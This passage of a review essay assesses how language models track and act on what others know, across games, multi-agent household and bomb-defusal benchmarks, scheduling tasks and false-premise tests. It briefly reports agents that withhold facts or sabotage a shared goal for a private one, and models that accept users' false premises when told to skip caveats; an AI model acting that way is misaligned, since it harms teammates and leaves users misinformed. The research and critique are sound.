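| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7 | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 91.1 | 0.181 | 0.133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7 | 0.074 | 0.544 |

The prompts for the last two models were worded differently, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. Even so, the gap the paper bases its argument on is much smaller in Mistral Large 2, the strongest of the ordinary chat models tested.

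The high prediction scores are also less impressive than they look. To get a prediction from LLAMA-2 or Mixtral, the researchers gave the model a list of past rounds and compared the probabilities it assigned to each way of completing the next line. After fifty lines in which the other player chose Rock, any program that continues text will favour Rock. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral directly about the partner's move, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%.

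Random play is the standard game-theoretic solution to Rock, Paper, Scissors because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues argue that this solution protects against the worst possible opponent. If a partner has played Rock fifty times in a row, a player who still chooses at random is ignoring evidence that this partner is not the worst possible opponent.

### Weak strategy or a weak grasp of the partner

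High regret could also come from trying out moves to learn their payoffs, or from playing badly for reasons unrelated to the partner. Trying out moves adds little regret here. The tabular learner started without knowing the payoffs and still lost only 0.083 points per round, while the language models had the payoffs in their prompts.

A more serious possibility is that a model chooses its moves badly even when it can predict its partner's. Riemer and colleagues tested this by telling LLAMA-3 70B Instruct, a later open model, its partner's next move. They labelled the moves J, F and B, so the model could not rely on knowing that paper beats rock.

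| What the prompt contained | Regret per round |
|---|---|
| Payoffs and history | 0.444 |
| Payoffs, history and the partner's next move | 0.238 |
| The same, with a reminder to maximise points | 0.153 |
| History, next move and reminder, without the payoffs | 0.103 |
| Payoffs and next move, without the history | 1.275 |

Riemer and colleagues conclude that the model fails to respond rationally even to perfect information about its partner. That is true, but it also supports the objection, because a player who knows the partner's next move has nothing to predict and only has to look up which reply wins. Even with that knowledge, more than half of the model's original regret remained. Without the history, the model did worse than random play, so it apparently could not read the payoffs and had been relying on which moves had won before.

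The other two games in the study have similar problems. In Battle of the Sexes, both players gain only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. Telling LLAMA-3 the partner's move barely changed its regret, which was 1.391 without the information and 1.343 with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a partner who always makes the same move earns more by defecting, with 10 points instead of 8 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 0 against a defector. A model can therefore get a perfect score without considering the partner, and one that prefers to cooperate will score poorly for that reason alone.

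Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible causes of a gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The model may lack the capacity, may have it but not use it spontaneously, or may represent the partner but not use that representation to choose an action. LLAMA-3's results point to a fourth cause, where the model cannot find the best action even when the prompt contains everything it needs. Regret alone cannot distinguish these causes. A fairer measure would subtract the regret that remains when the model is given the partner's move.

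Low regret is also ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, slightly outperformed the tabular learner although it predicted only 63.7% of the partner's moves. It could have done so by noticing that one move kept winning, which is all the tabular learner does. Its regret rose to 0.906 against a partner that always played the move that would have beaten the model's previous one. That partner is just as predictable, but no single move keeps winning against it. Riemer and colleagues accept success without a model of the partner, because they hold the behavioural standard discussed earlier. A partner that always plays Rock is a poor test for anyone who does require such a model, because it has no beliefs to track.

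### Results with newer models

More recent models do not show the random play that Riemer and colleagues observed. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people in 300-round games of Rock, Paper, Scissors. The opponents were 15 simple programs. Some followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat their own previous move or the player's, while others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did and beat more complex opponents. The instructions helped players somewhat by stating that each opponent's strategy was fixed.

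Newer models also adjust how much they cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with extortionate ones. The researchers asked the models to explain every decision, which may have prompted reasoning about the partner.

The change seems to have come with stronger models in general. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), an agent built on GPT-4o guessed at its opponent's strategy and tested the guess, but did worse than chance against a program that simply copied moves. The agent often mistook the copying, which people easily recognized, for a more elaborate strategy. An agent with a wrong theory of its opponent can thus do worse than one with no theory.

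In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5 play a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors against three programs that reasoned at increasing depth. The simplest did not consider the player's beliefs, while the most sophisticated reasoned about what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 outscored people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly and GPT-5's rose.

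In their second game, models could score higher without accurately predicting their opponent's choices. The model plays an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, and a program that adapts over 150 rounds plays an employer who decides whether to inspect. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek's chat model worked in only 1.4% of rounds and earned an average of 18.0 points. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 25.1. Its predictions were no better than chance, so the higher score doesn't show that the cue brought out an ability to read the opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4 points although its predictions were significantly worse than chance. GPT-4.1 improved the most and was the only one of the three that predicted better than chance.

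The prompt probably helped by breaking a habit of always shirking. An employer who learns that an employee always shirks can inspect every time, so the employee does better by sometimes working, even at the wrong times. Consistent with this, the groups that switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more. Without being asked for predictions, GPT-5 did about as well as people.

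Not every recent test shows the gap closing. *EnactToM* (2026) found that models from seven frontier families or versions were still much better at reporting beliefs than at acting on them in household coordination tasks.

### Separating winning from modelling the opponent

If a model can win without predicting its opponent, researchers need to measure its success and its predictions separately during the game. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) does this with a game of hide-and-seek in which each player picks one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse.

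Some opponents were simple programs, including one that repeats its move after a win and changes it after a loss. Others stored explicit beliefs about the player and updated them after every round. For these opponents, the researchers knew exactly the probability the program gave to the player choosing a certain option (its belief) and the probability that the program would choose that option itself (its next action). They could therefore score a model's winnings, its forecasts and its reports of the opponent's belief against known values. These values provide the ground truth that Sally–Anne stories lack, though they are numbers in a program and not a person's mental states.

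An agent can win with a very inaccurate estimate of what its opponent will do. Suppose the opponent will choose the left option with probability 0.55. A seeker who estimates the probability at 0.95 still makes the right choice, because any estimate above 0.5 leads to the same move.

A model can also win by exploiting one opponent's weakness. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by rewarding correct predictions and replies. As the seeker, it averaged 38.3 points out of 50 against the program that repeats winning moves, but it averaged only 1.0 against one of the belief-tracking programs and lost 8.6 against GPT-5.4. The high score shows that the model learned the first program's pattern, not that it could track an opponent's beliefs.

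Another trained version had the opposite problem from LLAMA-2. It acted on its forecasts, and the steps from forecast to final move agreed more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts had a larger error than a constant guess of 50%, so this consistency was of little use.

The most informative experiment tests the objection about strategy. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the records of earlier rounds and had it estimate the opponent's belief, forecast the opponent's move and choose its own. Over 54 decisions, it chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it used its own estimate of the opponent's belief and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the correct belief. The correct belief also reduced the average squared error of its forecasts from 0.043 to 0.015. Beliefs taken from other matches did not have this benefit, so the improvement came from the correct information and not from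 having a belief in the prompt.

GPT-5.4 therefore mostly had difficulty working out what the opponent believed, while LLAMA-3 could not reliably choose a reply even when the opponent's move was known. The comparison is loose because a game with two options is easier than one with three. In a larger set of 24 matches, GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's belief had about twice the error of always guessing 50%. The records did contain useful information, since a predictor trained on other matches forecast the opponent's moves from the same records with a third of GPT-5.4's error, although GPT-5.4 had no such practice.

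These results are limited because the 54 decisions come from only six recorded matches, and the model's choices could not affect what happened next. Using a supplied belief also takes only one step, because a seeker who expects the player to go left just goes left too. GPT-5.4 may have followed that rule without representing a belief in any deeper sense.

Asking for predictions during live play helped one model and seemed to hurt another. GPT-5.4 scored 9.0 more points per 50-round match as the hider when it had to describe its opponent's strategy and predict the next move before acting, but its gain of 1.7 points as the seeker could have been chance. Against the program that repeats winning moves, Qwen2.5-32B scored 26.8 fewer points as the seeker and 31.9 fewer as the hider, although differences in wording and set-up between its two sets of matches may explain some of the drop.

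### Choosing the same word without talking

Repeated games reward players for noticing patterns, which makes it hard to distinguish pattern-finding from reasoning about knowledge. EAST, the word-choosing game by Rocca and colleagues, avoids this problem because the players meet only once. They have to find a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the other to choose it too.

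In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected choice depends on who knows the other's profession.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It suits both professions, and nothing favours the tailor's own word over the surgeon's |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can rely only on surgery, and knows that the tailor knows this |
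| Neither player | bicycle | Any word tied to a profession depends on something the partner does not know |

When only the tailor knows, the tailor has to ignore their own profession even though the prompt features it prominently. A player who always picks the word that suits both professions is right only when both players know. Good results in all three conditions are therefore much better evidence that a player adapts to its partner than good results in one.

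The expected answer in the last row of the table, "bicycle", is open to dispute. To a surgeon who knows nothing about the partner, "fabric" is as unrelated to surgery as "bicycle" is. The surgeon can single out "bicycle" only by noticing that the other three words are connected, with "stitches" linking "fabric" to "scalpel". But "stitches" then stands out too, as the centre of that group. Two players who both chose "stitches" for this reason would win the game, but Rocca and colleagues would not count that as the expected result. They have not tested people, so nobody knows whether people would choose "bicycle".

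Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models. Each model played 90 games, one for each combination of ten scenarios, three knowledge conditions and three prompts. One prompt asked for an immediate choice, another asked the model to think step by step, and the third told it to think about what each player knew about the other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled only when neither player knew the other's profession and the prompt did not tell it to consider what its partner knew. Like the reminder in SimpleToM, that instruction gives the model no new facts.

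Most of the other models matched on the expected word in only about 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew the other's job. Two players choosing at random would match on it in about 6% of games (1 in 16). The player who knew more usually made the mistake. For example, a tailor would choose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew their partner was a tailor. When neither player knew the other's job, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the prompt about knowledge and in almost none with the other two prompts.

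Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models can handle the game, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only large frontier model they tested. They also ran only ten games for each combination of model, condition and prompt. A model with a long-run win rate of 80% has about an 11% chance of winning all ten. The scenarios also overlap, with two of them pairing a tailor with a surgeon in nearly the same words.

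Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which could have given it an advantage. The expected answers depend on which words Gemini associates most strongly with a profession, and another model might reasonably differ on whether "drill" fits a dentist or a construction worker better. Gemini also judged the reasoning traces, but this could not affect the main scores, which depend only on whether the two words match.

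The traces suggest why models failed. In many, the model misstated or ignored what its partner knew. In many others, it described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to match its partner's word. Like LLAMA-3, these models had the information they needed but did not use it to make the right choice. In EAST, models don't even have to work out that information, because the prompt tells each player whether the other knows who they are.

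## Shared tasks in which each agent knows something different

The prompts in EAST give help that colleagues at work rarely get. One colleague may have seen the client's budget while another has the key to the storeroom, and each has to work out what the others are missing. Researchers recreate this by giving several AI agents a common goal and dividing the necessary facts among them. An agent can then ruin the team's result by keeping a vital fact to itself or by telling a teammate who cannot act on it.

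### How EnactToM builds a task

*EnactToM* contains 300 tasks set in a simulated house, most of them for three agents. Each agent receives private notes, called secrets, which may name the cabinet where an object belongs or a room the agent cannot enter. Every task closes some rooms to some agents and limits how many messages they can send, and 57% of the tasks also restrict who can message whom. In half of the tasks, the agents have private goals as well as the shared one.

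A language-model agent writes the tasks, starting from a goal in a formal planning language. The goal combines physical conditions, such as a bowl being on a table, with conditions about knowledge. If p is the fact that the bowl is on the table, K_B(p) means that agent B knows p, which requires B to have seen it or heard it from someone. K_A(K_B(p)) means that agent A knows that B knows p. The tasks nest K up to three levels deep.

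A standard planning program can check that such a goal is achievable by treating "observe" and "tell" as steps, like "move" and "open", with each "tell" using up a message. In one example, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table, sees it there, and sends agent 0 one message saying that the bowl is on the table and another saying that agent 1 knows this. Only the formal version needs the second message, because in ordinary conversation the first would convey both facts.

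The team solves the task if all the physical conditions hold at the end, whether or not the knowledge conditions do. The researchers turn the knowledge conditions into questions that each agent answers after the episode, such as what agent 2 would report about whether a cabinet is open. Each task gives an action score, which measures functional theory of mind, and a belief score, which measures literal theory of mind.

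A team might also fail because it cannot find the bowl. The researchers therefore first run each task with all the secrets revealed to every agent, and reject it if the agents still fail. Without this full-information control, 51% of the generated tasks turned out to be unsolvable.

Nobody asks the agents about beliefs until the episode is over, but the secrets can contain cues. The instructions to the task-writing agent include an example secret with the wording "you must be confident a teammate knows" that a stand is open. But the researchers forbid secrets that specify whom to inform or when. When they relaxed this rule, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, presumably because the agents could follow the instructions without working out who lacked which fact.

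### The hidden cabinet

One of the cooperative tasks requires the agents to put a picture frame on the right cabinet.

| Agent | What it alone knows | Where it may not go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The frame belongs on cabinet 43, in the kitchen | Kitchen |
| 1 | The frame is on a stool in the closet | Closet |
| 2 | Neither of these facts | – |

Agent 2 can enter both rooms, so it is the natural one to carry the frame, but it knows the least. Two early messages would be enough, one from agent 0 telling it which cabinet to use and one from agent 1 telling it where the frame is.

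In the recorded run, agent 0 spent the first four turns searching for objects and sent no messages. On turn 5, agent 1 told agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it on cabinet 40, which was a guess. Agent 2 did so on turn 10, and agent 1 used its last message to confirm that everything was finished. Agent 0 did not mention cabinet 43 until turn 16, when the episode was nearly over and agent 2 had no messages left.

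*EnactToM* blames agent 0 for withholding the fact, but agent 1 made an equally serious mistake by naming a cabinet it had no information about. The models in Ackerman's game similarly failed to notice that they lacked information.

An agent could also have solved this task without representing what anyone believes, by following a simple rule of immediately sending its secrets to whoever can use them. The benchmark has no matched cases in which the teammate already knows the cabinet, so only the message limit penalises an agent for telling everyone everything.

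### How to read the zero

The researchers ran seven models three times on each task in a standard split and a hard split. No model solved any hard task in all three runs. The table gives the average percentage of successful runs. For models marked with an asterisk, some runs are missing and count as failures.

| Model | Standard, action | Standard, belief | Hard, action | Hard, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
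| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

The abstract compares the 0% with an average belief score of 45.0%. (The introduction calls 45.0% the maximum, but the table shows that it is the average.) The 0% requires three successes out of three and the 45.0% does not, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap is still large when both are measured the same way. On average, the models succeeded in about 5% of runs on the hard tasks, compared with the belief score of 45%. Under the three-out-of-three rule, the figures are 0% and about 16%.

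Each split contains 150 tasks, but the reported percentages match a sample of only 40 per split (22 cooperative tasks and 18 with private goals). A model that could reliably solve 5% of such tasks would have about a 13% chance of solving none of 40.

The way the researchers chose the tasks also lowers the action scores. The task-writing agent worked from examples, and most of these were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed (90% for the hard split and 80% for the standard split). A new task was accepted only if a model failed it when the secrets were private and passed it when they were revealed. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it cannot show how often agents fail at shared tasks in general.

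On the standard split, the average gap between belief and action scores almost disappears, with the seven models averaging 19.1% for belief and 18.7% for action. Both Gemini models scored higher on action than on belief, while o3 did the opposite. From the standard to the hard split, the average action score fell by about 13 points, but belief scores rose for every model, by an average of 26 points. About two thirds of the gap on the hard split therefore comes from higher belief scores. Selecting tasks that models fail to carry out seems to have also selected easier belief questions, though it is unclear why.

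Even on the hard split, the two scores measure abilities at different times. The belief question comes at the end, when the agent can see the whole episode. Agent 0 might correctly report after turn 16 that agent 2 had not known about the cabinet, without having considered this on turn 4, when it mattered. The action score also requires a long series of correct steps, and passing the full-information control once doesn't show that a model can perform them reliably. A model that succeeds 70% of the time with all the secrets revealed would pass three runs in a row only 34% of the time.

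*EnactToM* therefore supports only a limited form of the claim that models can say what others know but cannot act on it. On tasks selected for failure, models are much better at reporting beliefs than at using them, but the paper does not show that this is true in general.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

The researchers read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of them to poor coordination of knowledge. They describe five kinds of failure.

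| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Withholding a critical fact | Agent 0 names the right cabinet only after the frame is on the wrong one |
| Not making sure that a teammate knows | An agent opens the fridge and tells nobody |
| Sabotaging the shared goal or revealing a private one | An agent announces that it will close the fridge, which the team needs open, and closes it |
| Wasting scarce messages | An agent twice messages a teammate it cannot reach, and sends its reachable teammate a less important fact |
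| Ignoring a teammate's limits | An agent twice asks a teammate to put a bowl in a room the teammate may not enter |

The last two are the clearest failures to adapt to someone else. The failure to mention the fridge is harder to interpret. The researchers assign 8 of the 40 failures to this type, but telling a teammate about the fridge is a knowledge condition, which does not count towards the action score, so something else must have gone wrong for those runs to fail.

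The agent that closed the fridge had a private goal that required the fridge to be closed. It may have understood its teammates but preferred its own goal. Announcing its plan was unwise if it wanted to succeed, but it was honest, and a developer might prefer an agent that announces its plans.

### Comparing a team with one fully informed agent

*EnactToM* uses the full-information control to filter tasks. Researchers can also use it to measure how much worse a team performs when its members know different things. In the bomb-defusal puzzles in *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026), one agent sees the bomb but cannot hear, another has the manual but can communicate only with hand symbols, and a third can cut the wires but cannot see. The agent with the manual therefore has to signal the answer to the agent that can see, which must then say it aloud to the one cutting the wires.

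A single GPT-5.6-Luna agent with every view, the manual and the cutters solved 90% of the puzzles, but a team of three copies solved only 41%. In one family of puzzles, where the environment displays instructions that contradict the manual, the single agent solved every puzzle and the team solved a third. In the basic version of another, where a light flashes a sequence that later drops out of the agents' message history, the single agent and the team both solved 44%. The difficulty there is memory, which a researcher might have mistaken for poor coordination without the single-agent control.

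Li and colleagues attribute about 60% of the 771 failed games to communication. Sometimes an agent told a fact to the teammate who did not need it and never told the one who did. Agents also tried to speak to the teammate who could not hear, although their instructions described everyone's limits. But agents who understand their teammates perfectly can still lose because they have not agreed on what a hand symbol means, or because their code takes too many rounds. The 49-point difference is therefore an upper limit on the effect of tracking teammates' knowledge, and the true effect is probably much smaller.

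The seven models in the study solved between 20% and 86% of the puzzles, and Gemini-3.8-Flash solved the most. Some recent models can evidently coordinate well when each agent knows something different, at least on puzzles that weren't selected for model failures. The ranking depends partly on settings. Qwen-3.8-Flash scored 20.4% with reasoning turned off, as in the main comparison, and 59.7% with unlimited reasoning.

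In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on legal, financial, medical and software problems. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that together support the right decision and are all necessary for it. Dividing these facts among the members of a team, instead of giving them all to one model, lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points across eight models. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in contracts, company filings or source code. An agent that has overlooked a fact cannot share it, which an observer could mistake for indifference to what its teammates know.

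Dividing information between agents does not always hurt performance. In *GPTNT* (2026), another bomb-defusal benchmark, Gemini did worse overall as a single agent with both the game and the manual than in a pair, though it was the only model that did. The researchers suggest that having separate roles helped more than dividing the information hurt.

### Supplying the correct belief

If researchers reveal every secret, agents no longer have to share information or work out what their teammates know. To remove only the second requirement, researchers can tell an agent what its teammates believe and leave the rest of the task unchanged. In the hidden cabinet task, they could tell agent 0 at the start that neither of the others knows which cabinet to use. Agent 0 would still have to decide whether to tell either of them which one it is, and when.

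Used together, the two controls narrow down the cause of a failure.

| Ordinary run | Correct belief supplied | All secrets revealed | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Working out what the teammate knows |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Using that belief to choose a message or action |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The task itself, such as finding objects or planning a route |

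The top row covers two different problems. Agent 0 may have been unable to work out what its teammates knew, or it may never have considered the question. Its success after being told that they don't know the cabinet doesn't distinguish between the two, because the supplied belief also cues it that their knowledge matters, like the reminders used with SimpleToM. Researchers can weaken the cue by supplying everyone's beliefs about every object, so that the agent has to pick out the belief that matters.

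### Meetings that nobody can attend

In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) supply beliefs in this fuller way. They tested six models on scheduling and household tasks, asking separately what happened, what evidence each person had access to, what each person believed, and what decision would suit that belief. The models also had to carry out the household tasks. The researchers asked each question in a new conversation, so a mistake in one answer could not affect the next.

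A scheduling example shows what it means for a decision to suit a belief. Three people, A, B and C, want to meet as early as possible, and everyone starts out free at two, three and four o'clock. B then becomes busy at two and C at three, and each tells only A. A should therefore propose four o'clock, B three and C two. Only four o'clock works for all three, but B and C can't know that. A model that proposes four o'clock for everyone has solved the scheduling problem without accounting for what B and C know.

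The real tests have five people, sixteen time slots and five meetings, and moving an existing appointment has a cost. A plan is subjectively optimal if it has the lowest possible cost given what the person knows. The model's account of a person's beliefs counts as correct only if all 80 calendar entries are right. This strictness is necessary because copying the true calendars would get 98.5% of the entries right when the changes were private, but miss every outdated belief.

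Claude Opus 5.5 gave a completely correct account of beliefs in all 455 cases but produced a subjectively optimal plan in only 309 (67.9%). Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, produced 227 optimal plans but only 66 correct accounts. It could produce more optimal plans than correct accounts because a plan depends on only some of the entries in an account.

Knowing the relevant beliefs but not using them seems to explain only part of Claude's result. On a matched set of 335 plans, Claude's optimal plans rose from 232 to 259 when the prompt described the correct beliefs in words, and to 283 when it gave them as symbols. Both versions contained the same beliefs, so the additional 24 optimal plans must be due to the format. Even with symbols, 52 plans were not optimal, and these errors cannot come from misjudging what anyone knew.

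Stating the beliefs in words also changed the kinds of error Claude made. The number of plans that were unworkable given what the person knew fell from 65 to 33, while the number that worked but cost too much rose slightly, from 38 to 43. Supplying the beliefs helped Claude respect the constraints each person knew about, but did not help it find the cheapest plan.

Most of the planning cases do not test perspective-taking. In 466 of the 485 cases that all six models completed, the best plan given the true calendars was also the best given the person's own beliefs, so a planner that ignored those beliefs could score 96%. The best plans differ in only 19 cases, which come from six scheduling problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right in all 19, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol were each right in 10. Claude's 67.9% therefore mainly measures how well it optimises a schedule.

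These tests also cue the model heavily, because the prompt tells it to plan separately for each person, using only the calendars that person believes in. A model that did well might still never do this in ordinary work without being told to.

### Fetching objects in a shared house

In Yin and colleagues' household tasks, the model coordinates two people, Alice and Bob, by giving them assignments, passing on messages or having them explore. An assignment to fetch an object is valid only if it names the place where the person assigned currently believes the object is. The model must therefore track Alice's and Bob's beliefs or change them.

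A simple program that used each person's beliefs completed 42 of the 43 tasks, while one that used the objects' true locations completed only 13. A third, which had people explore first, completed 39. An agent can therefore do well without tracking outdated beliefs if it has time to have people update them first.

The table shows how many tasks each model completed with and without the correct beliefs in its prompt. The last column shows how many correct answers each model gave when the prompt included those beliefs and the model only had to say where a particular person thought an object was.

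| Model | Ordinary, of 40 | Beliefs supplied, of 40 | Direct question with beliefs supplied, of 218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 8 | 218 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 1 | 216 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 | 30 | 218 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37 | 39 | 218 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 40 | 218 |

Qwen3.5-27B rose from 55% to 75%, which suggests that some of its failures came from misjudging what Alice and Bob knew. Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed, although it answered nearly every direct question correctly. In 35 of its 40 episodes it gave no assignments and kept sending people to explore, so its problem was running the task. The closed models already completed almost everything. Each task was run only once, so a change of one or two tasks means little.

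Yin and colleagues also gave the models a list of the evidence each person had gathered about where objects were, leaving the models to infer what the person now believed. Claude's belief accuracy in the household tasks then rose from 71.2% to 92.3%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 62.8% to 91.4%. Both models' main difficulty had been working out who had learned what. Claude's perfect score on the calendar tasks evidently did not carry over to the household tasks, where people learn things by entering rooms.

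Success in the task is also weak evidence that a model knows what everyone has learned. When the researchers supplied the route for moving an object, Claude completed every delivery but never gave an entirely correct account of Alice's and Bob's beliefs afterwards. When it chose the route itself, 71.4% of its accounts were entirely correct.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) tested pairs of household agents that could share what they saw but not their plans. Requiring an agent to predict its partner's next action made it mention the partner far more often, but lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information.

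### Showing someone where to look

The agents described so far coordinate mainly through messages and symbols. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) studies vision-language models, which process images and text, in a game where bodily signals also matter. Two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One agent, Marie, knows which one and must either help or mislead the other agent. Over ten rounds, both can move, turn and change their facial expressions, and every third round the second agent asks Marie a question. At the end, the box closer to the second agent opens.

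Each of 11 open models with at most 15 billion parameters played 200 games against a copy of itself. None did reliably better than chance. Three mostly failed to move towards either box, and several others favoured the same box wherever the reward was. A reference system with a hand-built module for tracking beliefs produced the expected outcome in 70% to 92% of games, depending on the condition, so the game is playable.

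The failures occurred both in giving cues and in following them. Most models did not produce movements and glances that pointed to a particular box. InternVL-14B, the largest model tested, produced such cues when it was meant to help, but its partner did not follow them. In one game with another model, the second agent ignored Marie's turn towards the right box and responded only when she told it in words.

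The study never scores the models' beliefs separately, although its title suggests that they had the right beliefs and failed to act on them. The prompt lists everyone's preferences and positions for Marie, states that the reward is in the box she prefers, and instructs her to match her strategy to a stated order of theory of mind. Yan and colleagues have in effect run only the version of the test in which beliefs are supplied. A failure to infer beliefs is therefore an unlikely explanation for Marie's poor signals. The result does not show that the models cannot use beliefs, however, because a model that stands still when it should be pointing to a box may not be able to steer a body at all. A further control, in which the prompt tells the agent to walk to the dark box, would show whether it can.

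## Observing unprompted behaviour in conversation and ordinary agent work

Agents that share a task are usually told that each of them has different information. But when a user asks an agent that answers email or drafts documents for an invoice or some search terms, the request doesn't mention that anyone might be mistaken. Researchers can still observe whether the agent takes account of what people know if they decide beforehand which behaviour would show it.

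### Four behaviours and their controls

The table shows four such behaviours for the community hall's AI agent, each with a control in which the other person already has what they need.

| Behaviour | The person lacks something | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Priya is due an invoice and has not heard that the van must use the side gate | She has already thanked the caretaker for telling her about the gate |
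| Correcting | Priya asks for a poster saying the hall closes at eleven, but it now closes at ten | She mentions the new closing time and wants a copy of the old poster for a display |
| Checking | The caretaker asks for "the small room", and two rooms fit the description | The caretaker and the agent have just agreed which room they mean |
| Helping | A volunteer opens folder after folder, looking for a seating plan that the agent has moved | The volunteer has found the plan and is now tidying the folders |

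*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) uses controls of this kind with requests such as "Can you open the window?" The listener knows that the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know, the listener should mention it. If each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window will open anyway, and mentioning the handle doesn't help. GPT-4o-mini often chose an action that didn't fit what the two people knew. The test was still fairly cued, because the model chose from four listed actions and some versions of the test stated the characters' beliefs outright.

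### Correcting a mistaken assumption

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that presuppositions make communication more efficient but become a risk when false. For example, a request to describe the Tesla Model S "when it first launched in 2008" presupposes the wrong year, since the car launched in 2012. The user probably believes the date but has not asked about it.

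Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 requests like this one. When the requests stood alone, the models corrected between 80.0% and 99.0% of the false premises. The researchers then added ordinary working details, such as the user's occupation, a required format and an instruction to avoid extra commentary. GPT-5.1's correction rate fell from 96.3% to 10.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 99.0% to 68.3%.

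These figures exaggerate how often a user would go uncorrected, because a model counted as failing on a premise if it fully accepted the premise in any of up to ten versions of the request. In a separate experiment with one version per premise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully accepted 4.0% of the premises and GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0%. A 4% chance of failure on each of ten independent attempts gives about a 34% chance of failing at least once, so Claude's two results are consistent.

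An instruction to avoid commentary also affects acceptance more than the working context does. Describing the user's situation raised full acceptance by an average of 0.4 percentage points across six models, while a mild instruction to stick to the task raised it by 10.1. With a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the premises when nothing discouraged comments, but 90.0% when the user told it to state the claim as fact without caveats. A model that obeys such an instruction may still have noticed the user's mistake, so researchers who want to know whether it did should leave the instruction out.

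*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on statements from a multiple-choice exam benchmark in five languages. It compared asking the models directly whether a statement was true with asking them for search terms or academic papers related to it. When the user only wanted help finding material, the models challenged the false statement in 65.3% of responses. They did so less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend, although a student who has read something false in a textbook needs the correction at least as much.

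The dataset also includes true statements, which can reveal a model that objects to everything but not whether a model is responding to the user's belief or just checking facts. Testing that would require prompts in which the user mentions the same false statement but makes clear that they know it is false, as in "My textbook wrongly says that…". A model that still explains the error has checked the fact but ignored what the user knows.

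Users may miss even a correct objection. The responses averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection. The researchers asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate false statements before and after reading a response. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation and 28.7% of the time after an indirect one. Explicit refutation was the only style that reliably corrected English and German speakers' beliefs. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by an indirect objection had a significant effect.

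### Checking shared understanding

People in conversation continually check that they understand each other well enough to go on, a process linguists call grounding. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), asking a question, getting an answer and acknowledging it gives both sides evidence that they share an understanding.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured these acts in logs of people talking to AI assistants. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%, which the paper presents as a threefold gap between people and models. But people playing the assistant in a third dataset also clarified in only 2% of their turns. Corrections are a better sign of trouble. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with AI assistants and 3% with human ones, though the tasks differed. The AI assistants also gave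 more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing assistants.

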